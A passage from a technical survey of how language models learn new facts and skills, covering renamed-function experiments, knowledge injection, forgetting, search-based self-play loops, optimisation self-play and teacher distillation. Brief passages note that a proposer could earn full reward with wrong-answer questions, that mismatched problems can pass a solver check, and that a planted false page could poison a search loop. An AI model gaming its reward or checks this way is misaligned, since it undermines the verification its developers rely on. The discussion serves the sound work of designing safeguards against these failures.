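The low scores on combined tasks may come from errors on the individual functions rather than difficulty combining them. A model that gets each function right 54.4% of the time, independently, would get all three right about 16% of the time, close to the 17.9% in the table.

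### Why reinforcement learning learned none of the names

A solver without documentation almost never guesses the name "kocito", so ordinary reinforcement learning has no correct attempts to reward. In one version, Yuan and colleagues removed this obstacle by letting the model write its attempts with the documentation and then updating it with the documentation removed. The correct attempts now contained the right names, but the score was still zero.

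To find out why, the researchers simplified the algorithm until it closely resembled supervised training. The simplified version, which gave correct attempts a weight of 1, ignored wrong ones and had no clipping rule, scored 51.0% on single-function tasks. They then put the usual parts back one at a time. A lower learning rate or a smaller batch reduced the score to 31.7%, but restoring either clipping or GRPO's advantages reduced it to zero.

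Clipping stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%, since the model last generated a batch of attempts. This hardly matters for a token that starts at 30%, but a name that starts at one in a million can rise only to about 1.2 in a million in the first batch. At that rate, it needs about 76 batches to become nearly certain. The listed settings suggest that the limit was especially tight in this test, because the algorithm split each batch of 10,560 attempts into 165 updates that all shared one limit. Smaller batches would reset the limit more often.

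GRPO's advantages cause a different problem, because they make every token of a below-average attempt less probable. If an attempt uses zwc.kocito correctly but fails because of a mistake elsewhere, the update makes the correct name less probable too. Yuan and colleagues suspect that such updates erase new associations before the model has firmly learned them, though they leave the exact mechanism open. Tasks that are easy with the documentation may not help either, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds, even if every attempt contains the correct name.

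These results are stronger evidence against the standard algorithm than against learning from rewards in general, because the stripped-down version also relied on a program to select correct attempts.

Reinforcement learning did help once supervised training had put some of the names into the weights. Yuan and colleagues sorted 100 failures from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it by cause. The share caused by calling array methods that don't exist fell from 37% to 10%. In one task, the model first tried to add up an array with a made-up .sum() method, but after reinforcement learning it used Python's built-in sum function. Wrong function names and misremembered parameters did not become much rarer. The model had apparently learned the skill of working around gaps in its memory without filling them.

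Self-written practice can help a model learn facts, despite Absolute Zero's score of zero. When the model wrote its own tasks and test cases with the documentation in view, supervised training on them gave 22.5%, more than half of what the curated tasks gave. The documentation supplied every new name, and the exercises helped the model learn them. In a separate test on the curated tasks, reducing the number of different questions hurt the final score, while reducing the number of solutions per question made little difference. A proposer could therefore be useful here for writing varied exercises, provided it has the documentation.

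The pattern also held for a 3B Llama model and a 30B Qwen model. After supervised training without documentation, they scored 42.2% and 50.6% on single-function tasks, while both scored zero after reinforcement learning alone.

### A model that stopped at fifth grade

Function names are an extreme case because they are pure convention, whereas school mathematics also includes things a student could work out. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained a five-billion-weight model on 88 billion tokens of web text, filtered to exclude anything American schools teach after fifth grade, when pupils are about eleven. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model answered that it is "a cat with two faces". A control model had the same design but learned from unfiltered text.

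Li and colleagues tried three ways of getting the restricted model to solve later-grade mathematics:

- **More weights.** Going from 0.6 to 5 billion weights greatly improved its elementary mathematics and helped somewhat in grades 6 and 7, whose problems overlap with earlier arithmetic. It made almost no difference in grade 8.
- **Further training.** Supervised training on elementary material followed by GRPO helped only modestly with later grades, whether or not the GRPO problems included later-grade material. The control model gained far more.
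- **Examples in the prompt.** Three worked examples raised the elementary score from 34.0% to 36.8%, but the later-grade score went from 6.0% to 5.9%. Written explanations of the method had no effect.

The last two results are weaker than they look. GRPO training used only problems that the current model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, which excluded those it failed on every attempt. The model also never trained on worked solutions to later-grade problems. Li and colleagues describe handwritten solutions for 43 elementary standards, so the examples given with later-grade problems may have demonstrated easier methods.

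Extra attempts did not close the gap. With 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many problems as the control according to the main text, but about two thirds as many according to the appendix. Its solve rate barely rose after about 100 attempts, though in many of the earlier pass@k tests base models kept finding new solutions well beyond that point. Li and colleagues conclude that the restricted model had no hidden later-grade ability that more sampling could bring out.

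Li and colleagues' experiments do not separate missing facts from missing skills, because the filter removed passages with exponents and root signs. A model that can multiply could work out that 2 × 2 × 2 is 8, but it cannot deduce that people write this as 2³. It will fail problems that use the notation until someone teaches it the convention. Li and colleagues suggest trying self-play and verifiers on the model next. A fair test would first teach the model the conventions, then measure how much of the later mathematics it could develop by practice.

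### Putting a document into the weights

If a model lacks a fact, developers can try *knowledge injection*, which trains specific new information into its weights. They identify what is missing, obtain a text that contains it, rewrite the text in many forms and train the model on the rewritten versions. Then they test whether the model can use the new information and whether it has forgotten anything else.

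One wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites evidence that recall limits models' factual accuracy more than storage does. Practice without new information might help a model with facts it struggles to recall, but not with facts it never stored.

The rewriting is necessary because training on the original text barely improves accuracy. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and asked the questions with the passage hidden. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. One reason is that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when asked what B is. Facts about popular subjects appear on the web in many different wordings, but a company manual may state a fact only once.

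*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) produces the missing variety with a method called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how each pair or group of three is related. GPT-4 turned 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. Training on this text raised an 8B Llama model's score on multiple-choice questions about the original documents, answered without seeing them, from 39.5% to 56.2%. GPT-4 scored 51.3% from memory, so the smaller model did not just learn what GPT-4 already knew about the documents.

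Yang and colleagues state that rewriting creates no knowledge. They model a document as a network of entities joined by stated relations. If the text links A to B and B to C, a rewrite can spell out how A relates to C, and the trained model can then memorise that relation. In the long run, the model can learn every relation that some path in the original network supports, but no others. For example, if a text describes two unconnected groups of ten people, rewriting can relate at most 90 of the 190 possible pairs.

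A rewriter does not have to be stronger than the model it helps to train, although GPT-4 was much stronger. In SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B writes its own training material, called *self-edits*. SEAL has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, lists its implications and trains on the list. The outer loop tests the updated model on questions about the passage and trains the original model to write more lists like the ones that worked best.

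| Training material for one passage | Accuracy with the passage hidden (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| Passage and self-edits after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 |

The model learned to write training material that worked slightly better for it than GPT-4.1's. But each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required training and testing a separate copy of the model. People also supplied the passages, the questions that decided the reward, and the instruction to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own instructions instead.

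The quantity and variety of the training text matter more than having a trained rewriter. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts that ask for formats such as mind maps, case studies, discussions and teacher-style explanations. The same Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 3,200 of these texts for each of 200 SQuAD passages. After training on them, it answered 91.3% of the questions without seeing the passages, compared with 91.4% for the untrained model when it could read them. Training on the same amount of text from SEAL's trained rewriter gave only 74.2%, because the rewriter's output had become repetitive, much as a self-play proposer's questions do. Training on simple rephrasings gave 86.9%.

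So once a model has a passage, it can teach itself almost everything it needs to answer these questions, without a stronger teacher. This takes a lot of compute, because the training text was about 4,000 times as long as the original. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) propose adding variety with less compute by replacing random input tokens while leaving the tokens the model must predict unchanged. They report consistent gains over ordinary training on the documents.

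In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that gains leveled off when they trained on only rewritten documents or only question-answer pairs, but continued with an equal mixture of the two. They think the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions mainly teach the skill of recalling them. Adding questions about unrelated medical records made training on a set of stories more efficient, which supports this explanation. Questions about the stories themselves worked even better, so they must have taught some facts too. An 8B model trained on the mixture did slightly better from memory than a model that could look up passages.

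### What new facts do to old ones

Injecting new facts can also make a model less accurate about things it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported that during fine-tuning, models learn unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and that their tendency to make false statements rises in proportion to how many unfamiliar facts they learn. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites one possible reason: newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

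Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with 8,000 facts that a small Qwen model knew and 8,000 that it did not. They tested the model on other facts it had known before training. Its accuracy on these rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts.

| Training | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
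|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts only | none supplied | 96 |
| Familiar and new facts | 95 | 78 |
| The same, updating only the attention layers | 1 | 93 |
| The same, with self-distillation | about 93 or more | 91 |

Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, protected the old facts but almost completely kept the model from learning the new ones. *Self-distillation* preserved the old facts and taught the new ones by adding a penalty whenever the model's token probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself.

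The model still had room for more facts, and the loss seems to have come from new facts that resembled old ones, as most useful new facts do. Kaplan and colleagues taught it invented facts about places with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting.

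The remedy also worked on 15,000 examples from an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, where it reduced the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. A loop that keeps adding documents would need similar protection at every step. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another without such protection, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

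## Search engines, code interpreters and other tools as sources of truth

A model that can look facts up does not have to store them all in its weights, so it can avoid some of the forgetting that comes with learning new ones. A tool in a self-play loop can also check the solver's answers, but most tools are good at only one of these jobs. A Python interpreter can show what a program returns but can't supply facts about castles or treaties, while a search engine can find a page on almost any subject but doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

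A loop built on search therefore needs a separate judge, usually a language model or a comparison of short texts. In a loop built on an interpreter, the proposer has to invent the subject matter. The division isn't strict when the model can also run code and read the output while it works. Agent0, a 2025 self-play system, builds on this kind of tool use.

### A question about a castle

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which one model acts as both proposer and solver and can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in either role. Each round starts with an answer, and the proposer writes a question that leads to it. In one example, the answer is Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon, and the question has to take three searches to solve.

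The proposer works backwards from the answer. It finds that the architect Edwin Lutyens designed the castle, that he often worked with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, and that they created a garden at Hestercombe House, known for its orangery. It then generates a question asking for the 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who made that garden with Jekyll.

Simple rules discard a question that is very short, contains the answer or involved no search. In the document check that follows, a model receives the question, the pages the proposer found and four unrelated pages, and has to answer without searching. If it doesn't answer "Castle Drogo", the loop drops the question. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so without this check it could earn the full reward for a question with a wrong answer.

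The solver gets only the question and makes five attempts to answer it, running its own searches. In the example, it looked up the architect, then searched for a castle by Lutyens in Devon, and found the answer in two searches instead of three.

The document check raised a 7B model's score from 49.5 to 60.0 on benchmarks that mostly need one fact, and from 36.7 to 41.6 on those that need several. The second gain is less certain, because with seven unrelated pages instead of four, the model scored only 35.9 on the harder benchmarks, slightly worse than with no check.

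The method that Lu and colleagues describe as needing no supervision used other outside inputs besides a search engine. They drew the 50,000 starting answers from public training sets, including those of two of the test benchmarks. The model that ran the document check had 32 billion weights, more than four times as many as the 7B models they trained.

### Self-play against human-written questions

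Search-R1, a 7B model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning on human-written questions, averaged 53.9 on seven question-answering benchmarks in Lu and colleagues' tests. Self-play raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 22.3 to 48.7 and the instruction-tuned version from 41.5 to 49.5, leaving both below Search-R1. Self-play also raised Search-R1's score to 55.7, so training on questions generated in the loop can evidently still improve a model already trained on human-written ones.

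*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to supervised training without using a list of answers. Its proposer takes answers from the passages it reads and writes questions that need one to four steps. The solver attempts each question five times. The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 if exactly one attempt succeeds, falls to 0.25 if four do, and is 0 if none or all five do.

The table averages their results over three benchmarks whose questions need one fact and four whose questions need several. The scores are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference, a stricter standard than the language-model judge Lu and colleagues used.

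| | 3B, one fact | 3B, several facts | 7B, one fact | 7B, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 16.7 | 10.9 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| Untrained, passages supplied | 42.6 | 15.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Untrained, searches for itself | 32.4 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 17.9 |
| Search-R1 | 40.8 | 26.6 | 46.9 | 32.1 |
| Dr. Zero | 46.7 | 22.0 | 47.7 | 29.3 |

Training by self-play gave better results than training on human-written questions when one fact was enough to answer, but worse results when the model had to combine several. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the 3B models were nearly level, with Dr. Zero (self-play) at 32.6 and Search-R1 (human-written questions) at 32.7. The 7B Dr. Zero scored 37.2 after its second round of self-play, 1.2 points behind the 7B Search-R1, and fell to 36.0 after the third round.

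Access to a search engine doesn't explain the gain by itself. Yue and colleagues also added search to R-Zero, the closed loop that relies on majority votes, and used it to train the 3B model. The trained model averaged 25.6, below the 27.0 that the untrained model reached when it was given passages. They attribute such weak results to proposers that keep writing simple one-step questions.

### Documents that the solver never sees

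In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), only the proposer sees source documents. It receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question and can't search, so it has to answer from its weights. Questions are either multiple choice or have a short answer that a program can compare with the proposer's.

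The proposer's reward depends on how much the solver's eight attempts disagree. It is 1 when four are right, 0.82 when two are, 0.37 when one is, and 0.04 when none or all are. Unlike Absolute Zero's formula, this one favours moderate difficulty.

With SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8 to 44.9 on a set of mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, and three other models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. All four scored higher with SPICE than with R-Zero or Absolute Zero, which Liu and colleagues ran themselves under the same evaluation.

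When the loop ran without documents, the model improved only to a limited extent, and the questions stopped keeping pace with the solver. This is direct evidence that outside text helps, but removing the documents takes away the proposer's subject matter, its facts and its source for the answer key all at once. Better answer keys might explain much of the difference, since true answers alone were enough to restart a stalled loop in the knights-and-knaves experiments.

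SPICE could in principle put new facts into the solver's weights, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to guess by chance, unlike a name such as "kocito". With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right in 90% of groups. The reward can then reinforce the correct guess, though it supplies at most two bits per question, enough to identify one of the four options. The benchmark scores don't separate facts learned this way from better reasoning.

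### Does the knowledge end up in the weights?

In the search loops, most of the knowledge seems to stay in the tool. The untrained 7B model in the table answered 22.7% of the one-fact questions from memory and 44.2% when given passages. Self-play added another 3.5 points. But the untrained model answered only 24.2% when it had to search for itself, so much of what it learned in training was probably how to use the search engine.

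The training method also makes this outcome more likely. Lu and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from the update, so training never directly makes the page's words more probable. When the model repeats a fact in its own reasoning, it can copy from the page, just as models in the renamed-function experiments could copy from the documentation.

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that models learn a skill. Tan and colleagues trained a 9B Qwen model on questions that it developed from 1,280 starting documents in an offline collection. Its score rose from 30.1% to 60.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard browsing questions whose documents come from a different source, and it also improved on five benchmarks that use the live web. Facts from the training documents can hardly explain gains this broad. According to Tan and colleagues, the base model already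 wrote valid search commands but searched ineffectively, and training taught it to search more deeply and follow evidence from one document to another.

The drawback is that the model still needs the tool. Researchers could measure how much information the model had stored by switching the search engine off after training and repeating the test.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* that a model cannot store everything. They study image generation, where one model draws and a second one, with eight billion weights, searches for text and reference pictures. The system does not use self-play, but the same choice arises between storing knowledge in the model and looking it up. The image generator can learn the design of Bhutan's flag, which is stable, but World Cup rankings change faster than anyone could retrain a model. Rare subjects are also a problem,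 since 93.1% of the 31,537 visual subjects in their data appeared in only one prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that blind search, meaning searching for everything, made a substantial share of the images worse. The open generators they tested treated all search results as authoritative, including irrelevant details and styles. They therefore first train the generator on pairs of better and worse images, so that it learns what it can and copes with imperfect references. Then they train the searching model to look up only what the generator still lacks. Scores were higher with blind search than with no search, and higher still with selective search.

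Wang and colleagues stress that the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge differs between generators and moves as a generator improves. They hope repeated rounds would keep moving it, but their recipe has only one round. SearchMaster draws a cruder boundary for text by discarding questions that a frozen copy of the starting model can answer without tools, so its filter can't account for anything the trained model has learned since.

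### Optimisation problems with a mathematical judge

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, use a tool mainly to judge the model's output. Their system, OPT-Zero, practises turning practical problems described in words into equations and code. In one benchmark problem, the model must find the cheapest way to meet three dietary targets with five foods, given each food's price, protein, carbohydrate and calories. The base model allowed at most one portion of each food, which made the targets impossible to reach. After self-play, the model allowed any whole number of portions and found the right answer, $32.

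In each round, the proposer writes a story, the equations behind it and a program to solve them. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solves the equations and supplies the reference answer. The loop discards the problem if the equations have no solution or no finite optimum, and cuts the proposer's reward if its program gives a different answer from Gurobi's. The solver receives only the story and writes its own equations and program. Each of these earns most of its reward by giving an answer within 1% of the reference.

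OPT-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score across six benchmarks from 56.2% to 81.6%. The best model trained on outside data, which used 50,000 annotated examples, scored 83.9%. Part of OPT-Zero's gain was possible without training, since a prompting method that makes about eight calls per problem raised the base model to 71.2%. With up to 16 attempts per problem, the base model closed much of the gap on the easier benchmarks but OPT-Zero kept a lead on harder ones, though 16 attempts are few for such a test.

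Gains were smaller on industrial problems. Of a set of 213, a 31B Gemma model solved 19 (8.9%) before training and 25 (11.7%) after.

Gurobi can't check whether the story matches the equations. If the story allows at most five trucks and the equations require at least five, Gurobi still returns a correct optimum for the wrong problem. Jiang and colleagues say that the prompt and the solver's task encourage a match. The loop also drops any problem that the solver fails in all eight attempts, which removed 55.7% of the problems that had passed Gurobi's check. Some of those were presumably too hard and others mismatched, but the loop doesn't distinguish between them. A mismatch could also survive if the solver sometimes makes the same mistake, which is quite possible when the roles that write and solve the problems share weights.

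### Errors that tools let through

Without safeguards, search loops produce many bad questions. Tan and colleagues had an untrained 9B model write 10,000 questions that were supposed to require several documents, then used another language model to sort them. Only 24.2% required several documents, while 47.1% could be answered with a single lookup. The other 28.7% gave away their answer or lacked support in the pages.

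Tan and colleagues reduced these faults by making the proposer write down a chain of linked facts from different documents before it wrote the question. After training with this method, 78.6% of the questions needed several documents and 6.4% were invalid. They also changed how they measured difficulty. When the reward depended on the solver's success rate, the questions drifted toward ones the solver could answer with two or three searches. When it depended on the fewest searches in any successful attempt, that number stayed between eight and ten. Each change alone improved a simpler version of self-play by about eight points on BrowseComp-Plus.

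A question with several right answers is harder to catch, because it looks like a question of moderate difficulty. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the proposer had to write a question whose answer was Otis Williams, and wrote only "Temptations singer". The Temptations have had many singers, but the proposer's pages were mostly about Williams, so a model reading them could give the expected answer. In two attempts, the solver answered Williams once and David Ruffin once. Ruffin was an equally good answer but earned no reward. Lu and colleagues add unrelated pages to the document check partly to discourage such questions.

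The document check tests whether pages support an answer, so an answer supported by a false page also passes. If someone planted a false architect for Castle Drogo on a page that the loop reads, the proposer, the checker and the solver could all agree on the error. Using a fixed copy of Wikipedia makes such tampering harder, but its facts go out of date. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce wrong and ambiguous answers but do not eliminate them.

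Computed answers can also mislead, even when a program's output stays the same between runs. OPT-Zero compares the optimal cost rather than the shopping list, since two different lists can be equally cheap. But a single number can be right by coincidence. In the food problem, sixteen portions of the $2 food meet all three targets for $32. A model that left out the protein and carbohydrate targets and used only the calorie target would also get $32 and pass.

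All these loops depend on answers that a program or a model can compare with a reference. Yue and colleagues limit their claims to short, verifiable answers, and OPT-Zero handles only problems with linear equations. Liu and colleagues argue that answers taken from documents let SPICE work in any subject. A document can supply the year a poem appeared, but comparing short answers can't show whether a new poem is good.

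## Stronger teachers that supply solutions

A stronger model can show a student model how to solve a hard problem by writing out a full solution, whereas a search engine supplies missing facts and an interpreter checks programs. This matters most on problems where all of the student's attempts fail, because GRPO then learns nothing from right-or-wrong verdicts.

A worked solution shows the student every step of a long solution that it would complete only once in 70,000 attempts. This provides only about 16 bits of information (log₂ 70,000), but the student would gain them very slowly from verdicts on its failed attempts.

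### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation uses full *traces*, the teacher's complete written solutions. The teacher solves a set of problems, a program can discard the solutions with wrong answers, and the student trains to make every token of the rest more probable. If x is the problem and y\* is the teacher's solution, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

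The weakness of training on a teacher's traces is that the student only practises continuing text that the teacher wrote. When the student later makes its own mistake, it has to continue from a position that the traces never covered.

*On-policy distillation* avoids this by letting the student write. The student attempts a problem, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, give the usual loss, which averages this quantity over all the tokens in a batch:

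$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y is the student's attempt and π_T is the teacher. Many systems estimate this from the sampled tokens alone, giving each token an advantage of log π_T − log π_θ. Suppose the student is solving a quadratic equation and writes the discriminant as b² + 4ac. If the student gave the plus sign a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is log(0.01/0.6) ≈ −4.1, so the update makes that plus sign less probable. The teacher can correct an attempt even if its final answer is wrong, so the student still learns from a group of eight attempts that all fail.

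This loss is called *reverse KL*. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push reverse KL gives a token shrinks as the student's probability of choosing that token falls. If the teacher picks a token 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the initial push is about 0.008 in the paper's units. *Forward KL*, which weights the mismatch by the teacher's probabilities, gives about 0.4, or fifty times as much. Training on traces is a kind of forward KL, so it is better at introducing steps that the student would almost never take.

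Developers therefore often combine training on a teacher's outputs with training on the student's own responses. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of Alibaba models that handle images, describes training the smaller models on teachers' outputs first, then training them to match a teacher's probabilities on responses they generate themselves. Developers can instead give the student worked solutions to only a few problems just beyond its ability and use reinforcement learning for the rest of its training, which needs less teacher output.

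Companies can also distil their competitors' models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". That November, an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A company that sees only the text a rival's model produces can train on those traces, but it can't use on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens.

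### Coverage at many attempts

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR rarely widens the set of problems a model can solve, but that distillation can. They tested a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k, and they conclude that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from its teacher. However, this evidence comes from one distilled model, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the teacher's ability from the effect of training on long solutions.

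The evidence for on-policy distillation is weaker. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8B checkpoint, which had already been trained on teachers' traces.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | not given |
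| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

The report says distillation expands the model's "exploration space", but the gain at 64 attempts is only one problem on each 30-problem AIME. The saving in computing is much more convincing, although it doesn't count the computing needed to make the teacher.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the base model, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. The distilled versions did better at up to about 64 attempts, but the base model caught up with more, as it does with RLVR. This fits the blind spot of reverse KL, since a student that learns only from its own text mostly gets better at choosing among the things it already writes. A teacher's trace can show it something it never writes.

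The results also vary with the size of the student. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into smaller models that reason at length. In one series of runs, the 4B student went from solving 40% of AIME 2026 problems at least once in 48 attempts to solving 70%, a gain of nine problems. The 0.6B student gained nine problems across three benchmarks but lost 22.

### A few solutions at the edge of the model's reach

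In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tried to widen a model's coverage with only a few dozen traces. Each round of their *boundary-aware curriculum RL* has three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers repeat this with three random seeds. "Frontier" problems are those it first solves after more than 32 attempts, and "Beyond" problems are those it doesn't solve at all.
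2. **Add solutions.** A teacher solves ten problems from each of these groups, choosing those closest to the easier end. The student then trains on the traces.
3. **Consolidate.** The student practises with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to stretch it but easy enough to produce some successes.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on each of five models. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

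| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The average gain was 9.8 points over the starting models and 10.3 over ordinary RLVR. The two AIME tests have only 60 problems in total, but together they count twice as much in these averages as MATH500, which has 500. With every problem counted equally, the gain over the starting models is about six points. Much of the lead over RLVR comes from the Llama model, which ordinary RLVR made much worse. Without the Llama model, the lead is 7.4 points. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did slightly better on two of the three tests.

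The starting scores are suspiciously low. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, while the Qwen team's distilled 8B checkpoint solved 90% in 64. Cai and colleagues' setup may have cut off long responses or failed to recognise correct answers. They prompted the teacher to put every final answer in a box, so a few dozen traces could have raised the scores just by teaching the student to finish its responses with a boxed answer.

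The experiment also does not isolate the teacher's contribution, because Cai and colleagues did not test the curriculum without traces, the traces without reinforcement learning, or the same number of traces on randomly chosen problems. They do not name the teacher, so readers cannot tell how much stronger it was than its students. The number of traces also varied, from 20 to 43 per round.

Results on individual problems are mixed. By Cai and colleagues' count, the five starting models failed 538 test problems between them, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The counts don't always match the reported pass@256 scores, which imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 53 unsolved problems rather than the 86 counted. Qwen2.5-7B initially couldn't solve 61 of the training problems. Over three rounds it was given solutions to 40 problems that it couldn't solve at the time, yet by the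 end it could solve only 21 of the original 61 and had lost the ability to solve 11 others. Giving a student model one worked solution evidently doesn't guarantee that it can solve the problem afterwards.

So the method probably lets these models solve more problems within 256 attempts, but we don't know how much of that gain comes from new reasoning. Testing a version of the curriculum in which each model writes its own traces, perhaps after seeing the correct answer, would help settle whether the teacher needs to be stronger than the model it teaches.

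### Does the teacher have to be stronger?

Tang and Yang's experiment with artificial facts gives the cleanest answer, because all of its teachers were the same size as their students. Each fact was a random table that maps two digits to a third. The starting student had learned 20 of the 25 tables and could apply them in a chain, where each step uses the previous result. It could not solve branching problems, which require holding one result while computing another. The teachers were copies of the student with extra training on the branching problems, the five missing tables, or both.

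Across four models, students that learned from a teacher trained on branching solved an average of 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar branching patterns. Students taught by an unchanged copy of themselves solved 0.7%. A teacher therefore needs something the student lacks, but it doesn't need to be a bigger model. The students may still have been building on rare successes, because the Qwen3-4B student already solved 1.8% of these problems before distillation.

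Facts were much harder to pass on. Students that learned from a teacher with the missing tables got only 13.1% of simple lookups right. Tang and Yang then switched from reverse to forward KL, with the student still writing the text, and accuracy rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Google's Gemma-2-2B. On-policy distillation can therefore teach facts if the loss gives enough weight to tokens the student seldom writes, so the paper's title is too broad.

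The pattern also held for real questions. The researchers trained a teacher on 809 questions about events in 2026 until it answered 84.6% of them correctly. After reverse-KL distillation on the same questions, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A different teacher raised the student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems.

In a self-play loop, the teacher's extra information can be the proposer's search record. In *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposer with a search engine writes each question by working backwards from an answer, which leaves a record of its searches. In one case, it began with a page on the Luna 19 space mission, found that the spacecraft was similar in design to the one that carried the Lunokhod 2 rover, and asked which country operated the rover. The solver sees only the question. A teacher, which is a slowly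 updated copy of the solver, also sees the record and scores each token of the solver's attempts. The solver learns from these scores and from whether its final answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven question-answering benchmarks, varying what the teacher could see. The average score was 37.9 without a teacher, 37.7 with a teacher that saw only the correct answer, 39.0 with one that saw half of the search record, and 39.6 with one that saw the full record. So the search record helped, and it did not come from a stronger model. The gain is small, however, and almost half of it comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions.

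For two of the three models in the study, the teacher mostly made learning faster. After one round, the π-Play version of Qwen3-4B scored 4.1 points higher than Dr. Zero, the similar search loop without a teacher. After three rounds, the lead was 0.6 points and π-Play's score had stopped rising. The notes also contain text from Wikipedia, so π-Play still uses outside information even though it doesn't need a stronger teacher.

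A November 2026 experiment removed even the notes. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, used Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. Its predictions usually improve from the first pass to the last, so Zhang made a teacher by continuing the trend a little further:

$$\log \pi_T = 1.5 \log P^{(4)} - 0.5 \log P^{(1)} + \text{constant}$$

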